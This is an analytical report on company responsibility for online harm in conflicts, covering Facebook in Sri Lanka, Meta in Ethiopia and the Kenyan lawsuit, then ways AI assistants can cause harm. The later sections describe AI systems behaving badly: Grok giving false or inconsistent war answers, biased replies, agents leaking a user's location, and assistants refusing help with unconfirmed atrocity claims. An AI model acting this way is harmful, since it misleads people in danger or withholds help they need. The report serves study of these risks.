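- **Incentivising harm.** The company makes someone else more likely to do it. A bank does this if it advises a client to cut costs on a construction project in a way that is likely to destroy the livelihoods of people nearby.
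- **Facilitating harm.** The company adds to the conditions that allow someone else to do it. A bank may do this if it finances a project that carries a clear risk of forcing people from their homes and does nothing to make its client reduce that risk.
- **Lacking due diligence.** A company that has not looked for risks properly is likely to miss them and so fail to prevent harm.
- **Knowledge.** The company knew about the risk, or should have known.

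The tests overlap because, in OHCHR's guidance, a bank facilitates harm by failing to act on a risk it knew or should have known about, and good due diligence would have revealed that risk. Responsibility depends on the company's conduct, so a bank that took reasonable steps has not contributed even if its client still does harm. The guidance also supports Ruggie's argument about Myanmar that a company can move from direct linkage to contribution by failing to act on warnings.

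Article One's summary does not give a separate verdict on each test, but its findings correspond to them closely:

| Test | Article One's findings |
|---|---|
| Incentivising | Algorithms designed to drive engagement, whether or not a post was true, may have made the harm worse; Facebook had since phased them out |
| Facilitating | Facebook failed to remove posts that broke its rules in time, so hate speech stayed up and spread |
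| Due diligence | Facebook had done no formal human rights due diligence in Sri Lanka and had little language and cultural expertise |
| Knowledge | Most of the civil society organisations said they had tried to raise misuse of the platform with Facebook, in efforts dating back to 2009 |

Documents from 2014 onwards give strong evidence that Facebook knew about the hatred on its platform, and it had at least three years of specific warnings before Kandy. In 2014 the Centre for Policy Alternatives published a study of 20 Facebook groups that spread hatred, and it later presented its research to several of the company's representatives. Sixteen of the groups were still on Facebook at the end of March 2018. In 2017 an editor from Sri Lanka met a Facebook representative at a conference, then emailed to ask for a Sinhala speaker who could respond quickly to abuse, but received no reply. The evidence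 for the years before 2014 is weaker. The date of 2009 depends on what interviewees told Article One, and *Facebook apologizes for role in 2018 Sri Lanka unrest* (The Jakarta Post, 2020) wrongly attributed the warnings to a single organisation.

The finding about algorithms is much weaker. Article One wrote only that they had "potentially exacerbated" the harm, and the summary does not identify the algorithms, explain how they affected Sri Lanka or give the date Facebook withdrew them. It also omits an experiment that the 13 groups had raised in their letter. Sri Lanka was one of a few countries where Facebook tested Explore Feed, a redesign that the company said would encourage interaction with friends and family. The groups said the test had hurt news organisations and businesses, and that nobody had told them why Facebook chose Sri Lanka or what it learned.

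Article One concluded overall that the platform "contributed to spreading rumors and hate speech", which "may have" led to violence. The caution about violence is reasonable, given HRCSL's evidence that organised groups planned the attacks. Facebook could still have contributed to the violence, because under OHCHR's guidance a company can contribute to harm by making it more likely, even if the people responsible might have found another way to cause it.

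BSR, by contrast, had found that Facebook was only directly linked to the violence in Myanmar, where the company had received warnings at least as serious. The main difference is that Article One counted Facebook's failures to assess the risk, hire people who knew the country and remove posts as the company's own conduct, which is closer to OHCHR's guidance. Article One also went further than BSR by telling Facebook to explore remedies, including public apologies, for harm it "may have contributed to".

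### A short summary, twenty months late

Facebook published the executive summary on 12 May 2020, about twenty months after the second field trip, along with summaries of its assessments in Indonesia and Cambodia. The summary is eight pages, including the covers, and misdates the Kandy violence to May 2018. Facebook's reply, *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), is longer than the summary and cites page 24 for a sentence that appears on page 4 of the summary, presumably because the number comes from the unpublished full report.

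Facebook said it had delayed publication because of later unrest and because it had put reducing the risks first. Hiring Sinhala reviewers was certainly more urgent than publishing the assessment, but a company can do both. Facebook had released its Myanmar assessment in full in November 2018, as Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) records. Because the Sri Lankan findings were still unpublished, local groups could not use them to press Facebook for changes after the Easter Sunday bombings of 2019, which deepened hostility towards Muslims, or during the presidential election that followed.

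The summary fell short of the Guiding Principles' standards for company communication. Protecting interviewees could justify removing names and identifying details, but not withholding the rest. Sri Lankans received the conclusions with almost none of the evidence, so they could not check the finding about algorithms or see how Article One had applied its tests.

In its reply, Facebook restated Article One's findings in milder terms. It changed a "lack" of formal due diligence to "limited" due diligence and left the finding about algorithms off its list. Facebook also wrote that a road-rage incident set off the riots in Ampara, but that incident happened near Kandy. The rumour about pills set off the violence in Ampara, as Facebook states later in the same document.

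### What Facebook accepted and declined

Meta's *Impact Assessment for Sri Lanka*, the company's current page on the subject, counts 28 recommendations. Facebook's reply addressed many of them:

| Response | Recommendations and measures |
|---|---|
| Adopted | More Sinhala and Tamil reviewers, with round-the-clock cover; automatic detection of Sinhala hate speech; a formal method for identifying high-risk countries; wider appeals; more local partners able to report posts directly |
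| In progress | Human rights governance; a programme for human rights defenders; better tools for explaining the rules in local languages |
| Declined | Software to predict when online hatred will lead to violence; open public comment on every change to the content rules |
| Not answered | An independent board member or advisory board for human rights; publication of reviewer numbers by language and location; a simple way for users to opt out of Facebook's selection of posts; figures showing who had reported removed posts |

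Facebook explained its two refusals by saying that predicting violence was possibly beyond current technical ability and that public consultation was impractical at its scale. It gave no reasons for the recommendations it left unanswered, even though its reply has a section headed "What we haven't implemented". Several of the unanswered recommendations would have let outsiders check on the company, and the opt-out would have reduced its control over what people saw.

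Some of the changes were substantial. Article One recorded that Facebook added 57 moderators covering Sri Lanka between March and September 2018. The company also changed the product itself, reducing the distribution in Sri Lanka of posts that people had repeatedly reshared. It limited forwarding on WhatsApp and reported that the strictest limit had cut the spread of highly forwarded messages by 70 percent. That figure does not show how much less harm people in Sri Lanka suffered. The reply contains no figures on how quickly reviewers handled Sinhala reports or how much hate speech they missed.

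In its reply, Facebook listed "recognition and apology" among the measures it had taken, but the apology was in a separate statement to Bloomberg. In the version carried by the South China Morning Post's *Facebook apologises for ‘misuse of platform’*, the company deplored "this misuse of our platform" and apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted". Facebook acknowledged the victims, but it blamed users for the misconduct and did not mention the ignored warnings. The spokeswoman was more direct in 2018, when she admitted that Facebook had been slow.

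The reply does not mention compensation. The government paid some, and by 9 May 2018 owners of damaged property had requested about 28.7 million rupees, then less than 200,000 dollars. Their losses were probably much greater, since the Los Angeles Times put the damage in the millions of dollars. One Muslim sawmill owner gave his first payment of 100,000 rupees to his 100 Sinhalese workers, whom he could no longer employ. Sri Lankan police told HRCSL that, as of March 2025, no court had convicted anyone suspected of inciting the violence.

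## Ethiopia and the dispute over an independent assessment

Facebook commissioned its Myanmar and Sri Lanka assessments after the worst of the violence, but an outside body asked for one on Ethiopia while a war was still going on there. The company, by then called Meta, promised to consider the request. Neither Meta's page on the case nor the outside body's later account identifies a published assessment that meets it.

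### The war and the languages

The war began in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government, with its allies, and forces from the northern region of Tigray, led by the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). By the summer of 2021 there were reports of atrocities in the neighbouring Amhara region. The two sides agreed a truce in Pretoria in November 2022, but Gathimba (2026) reported in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that it had collapsed.

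Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about whether particular posts should stay up and issues rulings on them. Experts told the Board that Ethiopian media carried almost nothing from the conflict areas, so people used Facebook to get and share news. Fewer than 10 percent of Ethiopians use Facebook, but a post could endanger someone without an account. Almost a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to give Ethiopian civil society groups a fast way to report dangerous posts.

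The Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo* gives the most direct account of Meta's language coverage in Ethiopia in 2021. Meta said it had human reviewers for the country's four most spoken languages, Oromo, Amharic, Somali and Tigrinya, but it named only Amharic and Oromo when it announced automatic detection of hate speech. If it had no such system for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, a hateful post in that language would probably have stayed up until somebody reported it.

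Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports a lawsuit against Meta, gives a lower figure. She told Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*, that in November 2021 Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, who spoke three of the country's 86 languages. Comparing three languages with 86 overstates the gap, because some have far more speakers than others. But 25 people would be very few for a country at war, and Meta's list of languages does not show how many reviewers worked in each or how often they were right.

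Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked company documents in 2021, told the US Senate that October that Facebook's ranking of posts by engagement was "literally fanning ethnic violence". According to Gathimba, one internal document shows that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, because removal could reduce its measure of "meaningful social interactions". This is evidence about the commercial incentives that BSR had not examined in Myanmar, but it does not establish how much the ranking added to the violence in Ethiopia.

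### The Raya Kobo post

In late July 2021 a man in Ethiopia wrote on Facebook, in Amharic, that the TPLF had killed and raped women and children and looted homes in Raya Kobo and other Amhara towns, and that Tigrayan civilians had helped. He said residents had told him this. The post ended with "we will ensure our freedom through our struggle". It stayed up for about a day and received nearly 5,000 views. One commenter asked whether people were ready "to settle this matter".

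Meta's software gave the post a rule-violation score too low for automatic removal. A human reviewer saw it only because Meta was sampling Amharic posts with high and low scores to improve the software. Two Amharic-speaking reviewers, one after the other, judged it to be hate speech. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided both were wrong and restored the post on 27 August. It did not tell the man until 30 September, after the Board asked.

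The translation of one passage was also uncertain. Meta's regional team translated it as an accusation that "Tigrean" teachers, health professionals and merchants were leading TPLF fighters to their victims. In the outside vendor's translation, the teachers, health workers and merchants were the man's sources, and he was accusing "the Tigreans, who know the area very well". Both versions contained an accusation against Tigrayan civilians, but Meta told the Oversight Board that the post did not target Tigrayans as an ethnic group. The Board called this explanation incorrect and lacking in detail. Meta also could not confirm that its two reviewers had applied the same rule, because reviewers recorded only the broad policy a post had broken.

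Meta had put Ethiopia in its highest risk category, and a crisis team met every week. The company had also opened special operations centres in June 2021, for the national elections, and in September. Each closed in the month it opened, so neither was running when the post appeared. Meta told the Board that none of its crisis work had affected its decision on the post. A minority of the Board's members found this "difficult to understand". They were right, because a risk rating is of little use if reviewers treat a post from a war zone like any other post.

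On 14 December 2021 the Board ordered Meta to take the post down again. It relied on Meta's ban on "unverifiable rumors" that make imminent violence or injury more likely. The Board cited the UN Working Group's report on conflict and held that Meta had to carry out heightened due diligence and prove that its measures in Ethiopia were likely to protect life. It said that without that proof, Meta had to remove the post. The Board quoted the Guiding Principles on both contributing to harm and being directly linked to it, but did not decide which applied to Meta.

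### Unverified or unverifiable?

Meta removed the post, as it had to, but disputed the reasoning. In a reply added on 13 January 2022 to its page *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Discussing the Situation* (2021), Meta distinguished two kinds of rumour. An *unverifiable* rumour is one that nobody can confirm or disprove in time to be useful. Meta removes it if there is also reason to think it will contribute to imminent physical harm. An *unverified* rumour is one that nobody has confirmed yet, and it may be an accurate first report of a massacre. Meta said the Board would impose a "journalistic publishing standard" on ordinary people and suppress true warnings.

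This objection is serious, but it is wrong about part of the decision. The Board applied Meta's own definition of "unverifiable". Communications in Amhara were cut off, journalists and international observers could not get in, and the man was not in Raya Kobo. Meta's objection is stronger against the Board's separate recommendation that the public rules should treat "unverified" rumours as more dangerous in wartime. It also has some force against the Board's complaint that the man had offered no circumstantial evidence, since a survivor who has just escaped from a town may have only her own word to offer.

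The main disagreement is about what a company should do when nobody has been able to check a claim. Meta waits for a warning from a fact-checker or a trusted partner (a local organisation with a direct channel to the company). Neither had flagged this post, so Meta said there "was no evidence" that the claims were false or unverifiable. But a blackout also stops partners from checking claims, so the lack of a warning from them proves very little. Some partners also doubted that their warnings had any effect. According to Gathimba, one partner in Ethiopia said Facebook's staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

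The Board was right about this post because its author accused Tigrayans who lived among its readers. An angry reader could find and attack them, and some commenters were already calling for revenge. Meta has the better argument about accusations against an armed force, since a warning that fighters are killing civilians can give people time to flee. The post contained both kinds of accusation, so removing it also removed the accusations against an armed force.

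Suppose somebody asks an assistant whether Tigrayan civilians helped the TPLF in Raya Kobo in July 2021. The assistant can explain that people have alleged this and that outsiders could not reach the area to check. It can add that a joint investigation by OHCHR and the Ethiopian Human Rights Commission found that Tigrayan and Amhara civilians took part in abuses in late 2020, but that the investigation did not cover Raya Kobo in July 2021. It should not simply answer that there is "no evidence", because many readers would take this as a denial even though nobody had been able to check.

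When a government is fighting a war, an assistant that treats its statements as verification is taking one side's word. In September 2021, for example, local officials in Amhara said that Tigrayan forces had killed 120 civilians in one village. The Tigrayan side called this a "fabricated allegation", and nobody could confirm either account independently.

Meta's defence of witnesses applies when a survivor asks an assistant to help her write down or translate what she saw, but it does not cover the assistant's own answers, because the assistant has witnessed nothing. An assistant that refused to help with any unconfirmed atrocity claim would fail survivors like her, whom heightened due diligence is meant to protect.

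### The assessment the Board wanted

The Board also recommended that Meta commission an independent human rights due diligence assessment of Facebook and Instagram in Ethiopia. Meta had to respond to this recommendation but was free to reject it. The Board wanted the assessors to examine:

- how people had used the platforms to spread hate speech and unverified rumours that made violence more likely;
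- how well Meta's measures against this misuse had worked;
- how well Meta had protected corroborated reporting on atrocities;
- whether its language capabilities were good enough to protect users' rights.

The assessment was to cover the period from 1 June 2020, five months before the war, to the present. Meta was to finish it within six months of its reply and publish it in full.

The second and fourth points went beyond BSR's remit in Myanmar. The assessment would also have supplied the proof the Board found missing in the Raya Kobo case. If Meta could show that other safeguards worked, it might not need to remove so many uncertain reports.

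Meta replied that it had already done several kinds of due diligence on Ethiopia and would assess whether a more focused project was feasible. It gave three reasons for caution.

Meta said that such projects often take a year or more. BSR's Myanmar study took about six months to complete and publish, but an Ethiopian study would have had to cover two platforms during a war and answer more questions about performance, so a year may have been realistic. Meta could have asked for a later deadline or published in stages, starting with language coverage. It already had records of its reviewers and audited its Amharic detection software every six months. Even a study that took a year from Meta's reply would have been ready in January 2023, two months after the truce.

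Meta said that the methods are "largely qualitative", meaning that they rely more on interviews and documents than on statistics. The Myanmar and Sri Lanka assessments were also largely qualitative, and Facebook still used them to change its policies. Interviews work well for finding out why people did not report a post or what a local insult means, but poorly for measuring how many dangerous posts the company missed. Meta could have given the assessors its own data for that. Meta also said that parts of the request might not be feasible in terms of "data science", but did not say which parts.

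Meta's best reason against an independent assessment was that security concerns may keep people in conflict zones from taking part. Some Ethiopian officials had spread hatred of Tigrayans, so a Tigrayan who spoke to a foreign company's assessors could have been in danger. Assessors could have interviewed Ethiopians abroad, though exiles see only part of a conflict and can still receive threats. The danger to interviewees did not rule out a review of Meta's own staffing, software and decisions. Meta's review of its conduct in Israel and Palestine, which the Board had also requested, went ahead even though that conflict was also unresolved.

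Together, the three reasons justify a narrower first report, a longer timetable and careful protection of interviewees, but not leaving the public without an assessment.

Meta said it expected to give an update on feasibility "within the next few months". Its page on the case, last updated in June 2023, contains no such update. *Hotel in Ethiopia*, a later summary decision the Oversight Board issued no later than May 2024, records that Meta had come to describe the recommendation as work it already does, but that it had published nothing to demonstrate this.

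The Board asked for an independent assessment, but Meta's due diligence was internal. Ethiopians could not check who had done the work, whether the assessors had spoken to Tigrayans, or what they had concluded about Tigrinya. Meta's statement that the work was already under way therefore did not satisfy the fourth step of the Guiding Principles, communication. The private work may still have been useful, and Meta may have published something since.

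The case behind that summary decision shows that serious mistakes continued after the war. In April 2023, during protests in Amhara, a Facebook user called for people to burn down a hotel. The post included a photograph of the hotel, its address and the name of the general who supposedly owned it. A user reported the post, but Meta left it up until the Board intervened. A single case cannot establish an error rate, but this call to violence was explicit, and a reviewer could have recognised it without verifying any rumour.

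### The lawsuit in Kenya

No assessment has been published, so the main attempt to establish what Facebook did in Ethiopia is a lawsuit in Nairobi. It concerns the death of Meareg Amare Abrha, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University in Amhara. In October 2021 Facebook users falsely accused him of supporting Tigrayan fighters and published his home address. A second post the next day encouraged readers to "drink his blood", according to Goldberg. On 3 November gunmen followed him home and shot him dead.

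His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts repeatedly. According to allAfrica, which published an account from the claimants' side, moderators removed neither of the two posts he had reported before the killing. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024) reports his claim that Facebook replied eight days after his father's death. He told Goldberg that Facebook had accepted in its reply that the posts broke its rules, and that the killers had quoted Facebook posts to defend the killing. If true, the first point would mean that the posts were not a borderline case like Raya Kobo, and the second would connect them to the killing.

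Fisseha Tekle, the second petitioner, reported for Amnesty on abuses by all sides in the war. Facebook users called him a TPLF agent and sent him death threats. He lives in Kenya and says he cannot safely go home. The third petitioner is the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works to defend the country's constitution. Amnesty has joined the case as an interested party, so it is not a neutral source on the dispute.

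They filed the petition in December 2022 in Kenya because a contractor called Sama was reviewing posts for Meta in Nairobi. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) lists what they want the court to order:

- a formal apology for the professor's murder;
- a restitution fund for victims, provisionally 250 billion Kenyan shillings (about $2 billion) for harm from ordinary posts and 50 billion (about $400 million) for harm from sponsored ones;
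- changes to the algorithm so that it stops promoting viral hate and demotes incitement, starting with the emergency steps Facebook took after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021;
- enough moderators for East and Southern Africa, and for Ethiopia in particular.

Meta asked the court to strike out the petition. It argued that it was an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events had taken place in Ethiopia, and that Facebook's users had agreed to bring disputes in California. It also said its contractor had stopped moderating in Kenya in March 2023. On 3 April 2025, Justice L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya rejected the application in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). He reasoned that courts should strike out only hopeless claims, that the parties disputed the facts, and that decisions by moderators in Kenya might have affected human rights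 beyond its borders.

| Issue | What the petitioners allege | What the High Court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Moderators in Nairobi failed to remove the posts, and Facebook also showed hateful content to users in Kenya | The case may proceed; a larger bench will consider how far jurisdiction extends |
| Moderation | Failure to remove incitement led to loss of life | No finding |
| Algorithm | Facebook recommends incitement and hate speech, and profits from it | No finding |
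| Discrimination | Meta protects users in some other countries better than users in Africa | No finding |

Reuters' *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) noted that the case could affect how Meta works with moderators globally. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes two earlier suits by moderators in which Kenyan courts rejected similar arguments. In the Ethiopian case, however, the judge relied heavily on where the moderators worked. A company that offers an assistant in Ethiopia but has no reviewers in the region could be harder to sue on that basis.

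Justice Mugambi referred the petition to the Chief Justice, who was to appoint at least three judges to hear it. Meta challenged the jurisdiction ruling in the Court of Appeal. Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* reported a hearing in Nairobi in about July 2026, and in mid-October Dark was still waiting for the appeal decision. The High Court then set a hearing for 12 November 2026 on Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add. It is unclear how the court ruled, but a ruling on that evidence would not have settled whether Meta bore any responsibility for the professor's death.

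## How an assistant can harm people in a conflict, and who is responsible

Abrham Meareg could report the posts about his father because he could see them. If a gunman had instead asked an assistant about the professor and received the same false accusation and address, neither the professor nor his son would have known, and there would have been no post to report. Outsiders can check an assistant's replies far less easily than a social feed. The company behind the assistant also bears more responsibility than a social media company, because its own software writes the text.

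### A public feed and a private reply

Readers can share a social media post, argue with it or report it, and researchers can collect such posts, as the Centre for Policy Alternatives did in Sri Lanka. An assistant writes a new text for each request, and usually only the user who asked for it reads it.

| | Social feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Another user | The model, at a user's request |
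| Who sees it | Anyone the software shows it to | Usually one user |
| What spreads | The post | The same mistake in many separate replies, and any text that users copy elsewhere |
| Who can notice harm | Victims, neighbours, researchers, moderators | The user, if they know enough, and the company, if it examines conversations |

An assistant's wrong answer can reach many people without anyone sharing it. Thousands of users might each read, in a private conversation, that a mined road is safe. A neighbour who knows about the mines might correct a public post within minutes, but she wouldn't see these conversations.

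Privacy also protects people. A woman in the north of the invented country can ask how to get treatment after a rape without her neighbours or the local militia finding out. If the company read every conversation to look for mistakes, she would lose that protection.

### False answers during fighting

Much of the public evidence concerns Grok, the chatbot on X, which replies publicly. Since March 2025, people have been able to question it by tagging it in a reply. When Israel and Iran went to war that June, DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting answers (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). According to The New Arab's *Grok shows flaws fact-checking Israel-Iran war, study shows*, Grok struggled even with facts that others had already confirmed. Michigan Public (2025) reported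 that its answers were more consistent when it drew on corrections written by X's users, but still contradicted each other.

On 26 July 2025 an Associated Press photographer took a picture of a girl in Gaza City, part of a set showing Palestinians struggling to get donated food. When users asked whether the picture was real, Grok replied that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing Islamic State in Iraq in 2014. Many people repeated this answer to dismiss the picture as a lie. The German broadcaster DW investigated and found the source with a reverse image search, whereas outsiders had no way to check the claims in Raya Kobo.

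The problem continued into the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began in February 2026. The Persian-language fact-checkers at Factnameh found in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* that Grok gave the wrong time and place for footage and answered inconsistently in Persian and English. An assistant that gives different accounts of the same attack in different languages could deepen readers' disagreement about who was to blame.

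All this evidence comes from one product, Grok, and mostly from people asking it to verify posts. Judging a video is a different task from telling someone whether a road is mined or how to treat a wound, so Grok's mistakes do not show how often assistants get those questions wrong. A 2025 Reuters Institute survey in dozens of countries found that about 7 percent of people used AI to get news, but Michigan Public reported that the companies had not shared data on how often people asked chatbots about current events.

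### Propaganda and fraud

An assistant can also do harm by giving users what they ask for. A militia's propagandist can request a hundred versions of a false story in languages he cannot write. Each version can use different words, so software that looks for copies of a known post will miss many of them. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) describes a hypothetical election in which hostile groups use poorly protected apps to fake recordings of opposition leaders. The example illustrates the risk but is not evidence of how common it is.

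Better writing may not always make propaganda more dangerous. The rumour about sterilisation pills in Ampara was crude, and people believed it anyway. An assistant probably increases the danger most where language barriers or the cost of writers previously limited a campaign.

Scam compounds in South-East Asia, including some in militia-controlled parts of Myanmar, make money by befriending strangers online and persuading them to invest. Many of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims. An assistant could help them write in fluent English, invent a life story and keep up affectionate replies for weeks. A human rights analyst would count both the people who lose their savings and the trafficking victims as rightsholders. A conflict analyst would add that armed groups may use their share of the money to keep fighting.

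Safeguards that check one reply at a time will miss much of this, because a message like "How was your day?" is harmless on its own. The company would have to notice that one account was conducting dozens of romances at once. That means analysing behaviour across conversations, including those of other users who have good reason to keep theirs private.

### Chat records, bias and agents

A chat history can reveal things a person would not post on Facebook, such as what she fears, where she plans to go and which of her relatives have joined the insurgents. A soldier at a checkpoint can read it on her phone, or the government can demand a copy from the company. A company that hands it over can contribute to the abuse that follows, as in OHCHR's example of an internet company. BSR warns that breaches of privacy can have especially severe consequences for human rights defenders in authoritarian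 states. Storing conversations only briefly would reduce the danger from both phone searches and government demands, but it could also destroy the evidence someone needs to prove that the assistant gave a dangerous answer.

Bias is hard to notice in an assistant's replies because each user sees only their own. An assistant might call one side's killings a massacre and the other side's a clash, or add a warning about extremism only when the user has a northern name. Someone has to compare many replies to find the pattern. Factnameh found that answers can change with the language of the question, but its findings don't show that the changes favour one group.

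Agents, which are assistants that can act through a user's accounts, bring further dangers. Suppose a woman asks an agent to tell her family that she is leaving by the eastern road tonight, and it messages a group that includes a cousin in the militia. She could have doubted a false answer before acting on it, but she cannot take back a message that the cousin has read. A soldier holding her unlocked phone could also tell the agent to list everyone with whom she has discussed the army, which might take him hours by hand. The OECD (2026) warns that two AI systems that are harmless alone can become more dangerous if they interact without safeguards. For example, an agent might give its user's location to another agent merely on request.

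### What people stand to gain

Aid organisations are already trying to use assistants to help people in crises. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital rights group Access Now, describes several projects. The International Rescue Committee's Signpost AI provides information through chatbots in several languages. Its staff choose the sources the model may use, review its work and limit the automated chatbots to low-risk questions. The International Committee of the Red Cross is exploring models that could support medical diagnosis where resources are scarce.

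The evidence for these benefits is also incomplete. Coppi found that most of the systems in the study were still experiments or pilots. In a survey of 2,500 aid workers that Coppi cites, 93 percent had tried AI tools, but only 8 percent of organisations had integrated them. These figures show that aid workers are interested in the tools, but they don't measure whether the tools have made anyone safer or healthier.

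People may also benefit from an ordinary assistant that no aid agency is studying. A displaced farmer can photograph a compensation form in the army's language and get a translation. A mother whose clinic has closed can learn how to prepare rehydration salts for a child with diarrhoea, and a widow can draft a legal claim to her house. The assistant should be compared with the help they would otherwise have, which may be a rumour, an expensive broker or nothing. Limiting Signpost AI to low-risk questions is sensible for a pilot, but the people with the most dangerous questions may have nobody else to ask.

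### When a company causes or contributes to harm

In 2018 BSR found that Facebook was only directly linked to the violence in Myanmar, because users had written the posts. A company whose assistant writes the text cannot use this defence in the same form. The OECD gives the example of a firm that *causes* harm to privacy by developing and deploying a generative model, training it on users' private data without properly informing them, and failing to stop the data from leaking into replies.

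By the same reasoning, a company that trains and offers an assistant causes harm if the assistant reveals a displaced family's phone number, or routinely refuses northerners help that it gives to southerners. In both cases the assistant's reply alone violates someone's rights. If the assistant falsely names a villager as an informer and a militia kills him, the militia causes his death, but the company may have contributed to it.

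BSR is more cautious about saying that developers cause harm. It argues that they are unlikely to do so on their own, because data suppliers, developers and deployers all shape the final product. This reasoning applies less to a company that fills several of these roles itself, as OpenAI does. BSR expects most disputes to be about whether a company contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to it, and says the answer will often depend on whether the harm was foreseeable and how good the safeguards were. The OECD adds that a contribution must be substantial.

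Under BSR's test, a company with adequate safeguards may owe no remedy, because remedy is optional for a company that is only linked to a harm. The company will usually be the first to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, and the people harmed can hardly dispute that judgement if they have never seen the assistant's replies.

#### "The user asked for it"

This objection fails when somebody asks an honest question. A father who asks whether a road is safe has not agreed to receive a false answer.

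The objection has more force when a user requests something harmful, such as a post calling for attacks on a minority. The user then has the harmful purpose and bears the main responsibility, but the company can still contribute to the harm. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, companies can contribute to harm done by individual users under the OECD's Guidelines, which also cover foreseeable misuse. BSR gives the example of an image generator whose developer does nothing to stop users from making nude pictures of real people. The user's request also cannot excuse the company from its responsibility to the minority, who did not ask for the post.

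A company has a good defence if it took reasonable precautions and the user hid their purpose. The OECD describes a university that obtains a workplace monitoring system for research, then secretly uses it on its own employees. The supplier has not contributed to the harm, because neither the stated use nor the customer gave it reason to expect any. Similarly, a developer has probably not contributed if its assistant translates an innocent-looking message that turns out to be a militia's signal.

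#### "The deployer changed the system"

If the app's owner in the invented country breaches its contract by removing a safety filter, and the developer did not know and acts once it finds out, the owner bears most of the responsibility. The OECD's guidance covers companies that modify and redeploy models, and the OECD expects each company to do its part without shifting responsibility to others. The developer has a weaker defence if it invited deployers to rewrite the model's instructions, since it could foresee that some would weaken the safeguards.

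The supplier can also make the change. Coppi traces the history of Karim, a chatbot for young refugees in Lebanon that non-governmental organisations developed with support from the start-up X2AI. It never got beyond a prototype there. X2AI, later called Cass, renamed it Tessa, and the US National Eating Disorders Association adopted it. Tessa gave only prewritten replies until Cass upgraded it to a generative system. It then began giving potentially harmful advice. Cass said the contract allowed the upgrade, but the association said Cass had never told it about the change.

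Cass made the change that led to the advice, but the association offered the service to vulnerable people and needed a way to detect the change. A deployer that uses a developer's model over the internet has the same problem, because the developer can replace the model at any time. The contract should require notice of such changes and enough time to test the new version before anyone in the north relies on it.

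### Responsibility along the chain

The assistant in the invented country depends on several companies, each with different leverage:

| Company | What it controls | Conduct that could make it a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safeguards, choice of customers | Supplying a model that it knows is dangerous in the northern language, without limits or warnings |
| Messaging app, as deployer | Launch, instructions to the model, stored conversations | Keeping sensitive chats unnecessarily, or ignoring reports of dangerous answers |
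| Telecom operator | Connections, prices, traffic records | Giving the army records that identify the assistant's users |
| Publisher of an open-weight model | Whether and when to release the model | Releasing it without testing for foreseeable misuse |

A messaging app that only carries text a user copied from another company's assistant has less responsibility, and its position is closer to Facebook's in Myanmar. A telecom operator that only provides the connection is further from the harm. It becomes more involved if it makes the assistant free while charging for news sites, because poorer customers can then get an answer but cannot afford to check it.

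An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The OECD treats distributing one as a form of deployment, so a publisher that gives its model away still has to carry out due diligence. It has to do most of this before release, because afterwards it loses most of its leverage and cannot suspend a militia's account or recall every copy. But a local clinic could run the model on its own computer, keep patients' questions off foreign servers and continue using it if the publisher left the country.

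### A government or army as the customer

Selling to a government at war is even riskier, because the customer may be the one committing abuses. Microsoft's dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense are a well-documented example, though they involve cloud storage and AI services rather than a chat assistant.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which belongs to military intelligence. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited such use.

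Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the first results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had disabled some of the services it provided to one unit.

The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in such an investigation. Microsoft had good reason to keep that promise, which protects hospitals and human rights groups as well as armies. The investigators relied on financial statements, emails and other company records, which provided the evidence Microsoft cited. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access". Microsoft's records alone might not have proved surveillance, but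 they could have prompted the company to question a military customer before journalists did.

The effect of disabling the services is uncertain, and one supplier acting alone had limited leverage. AP reported, in an article carried by SecurityWeek, that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor.

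In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights due diligence worked, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) records. The following May the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations asked the company to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Microsoft published its summary in June 2026 and announced five measures:

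- stronger checks before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries;
- regular reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, along with work on what should trigger extra due diligence;
- more guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products;
- a new channel through which employees can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish.

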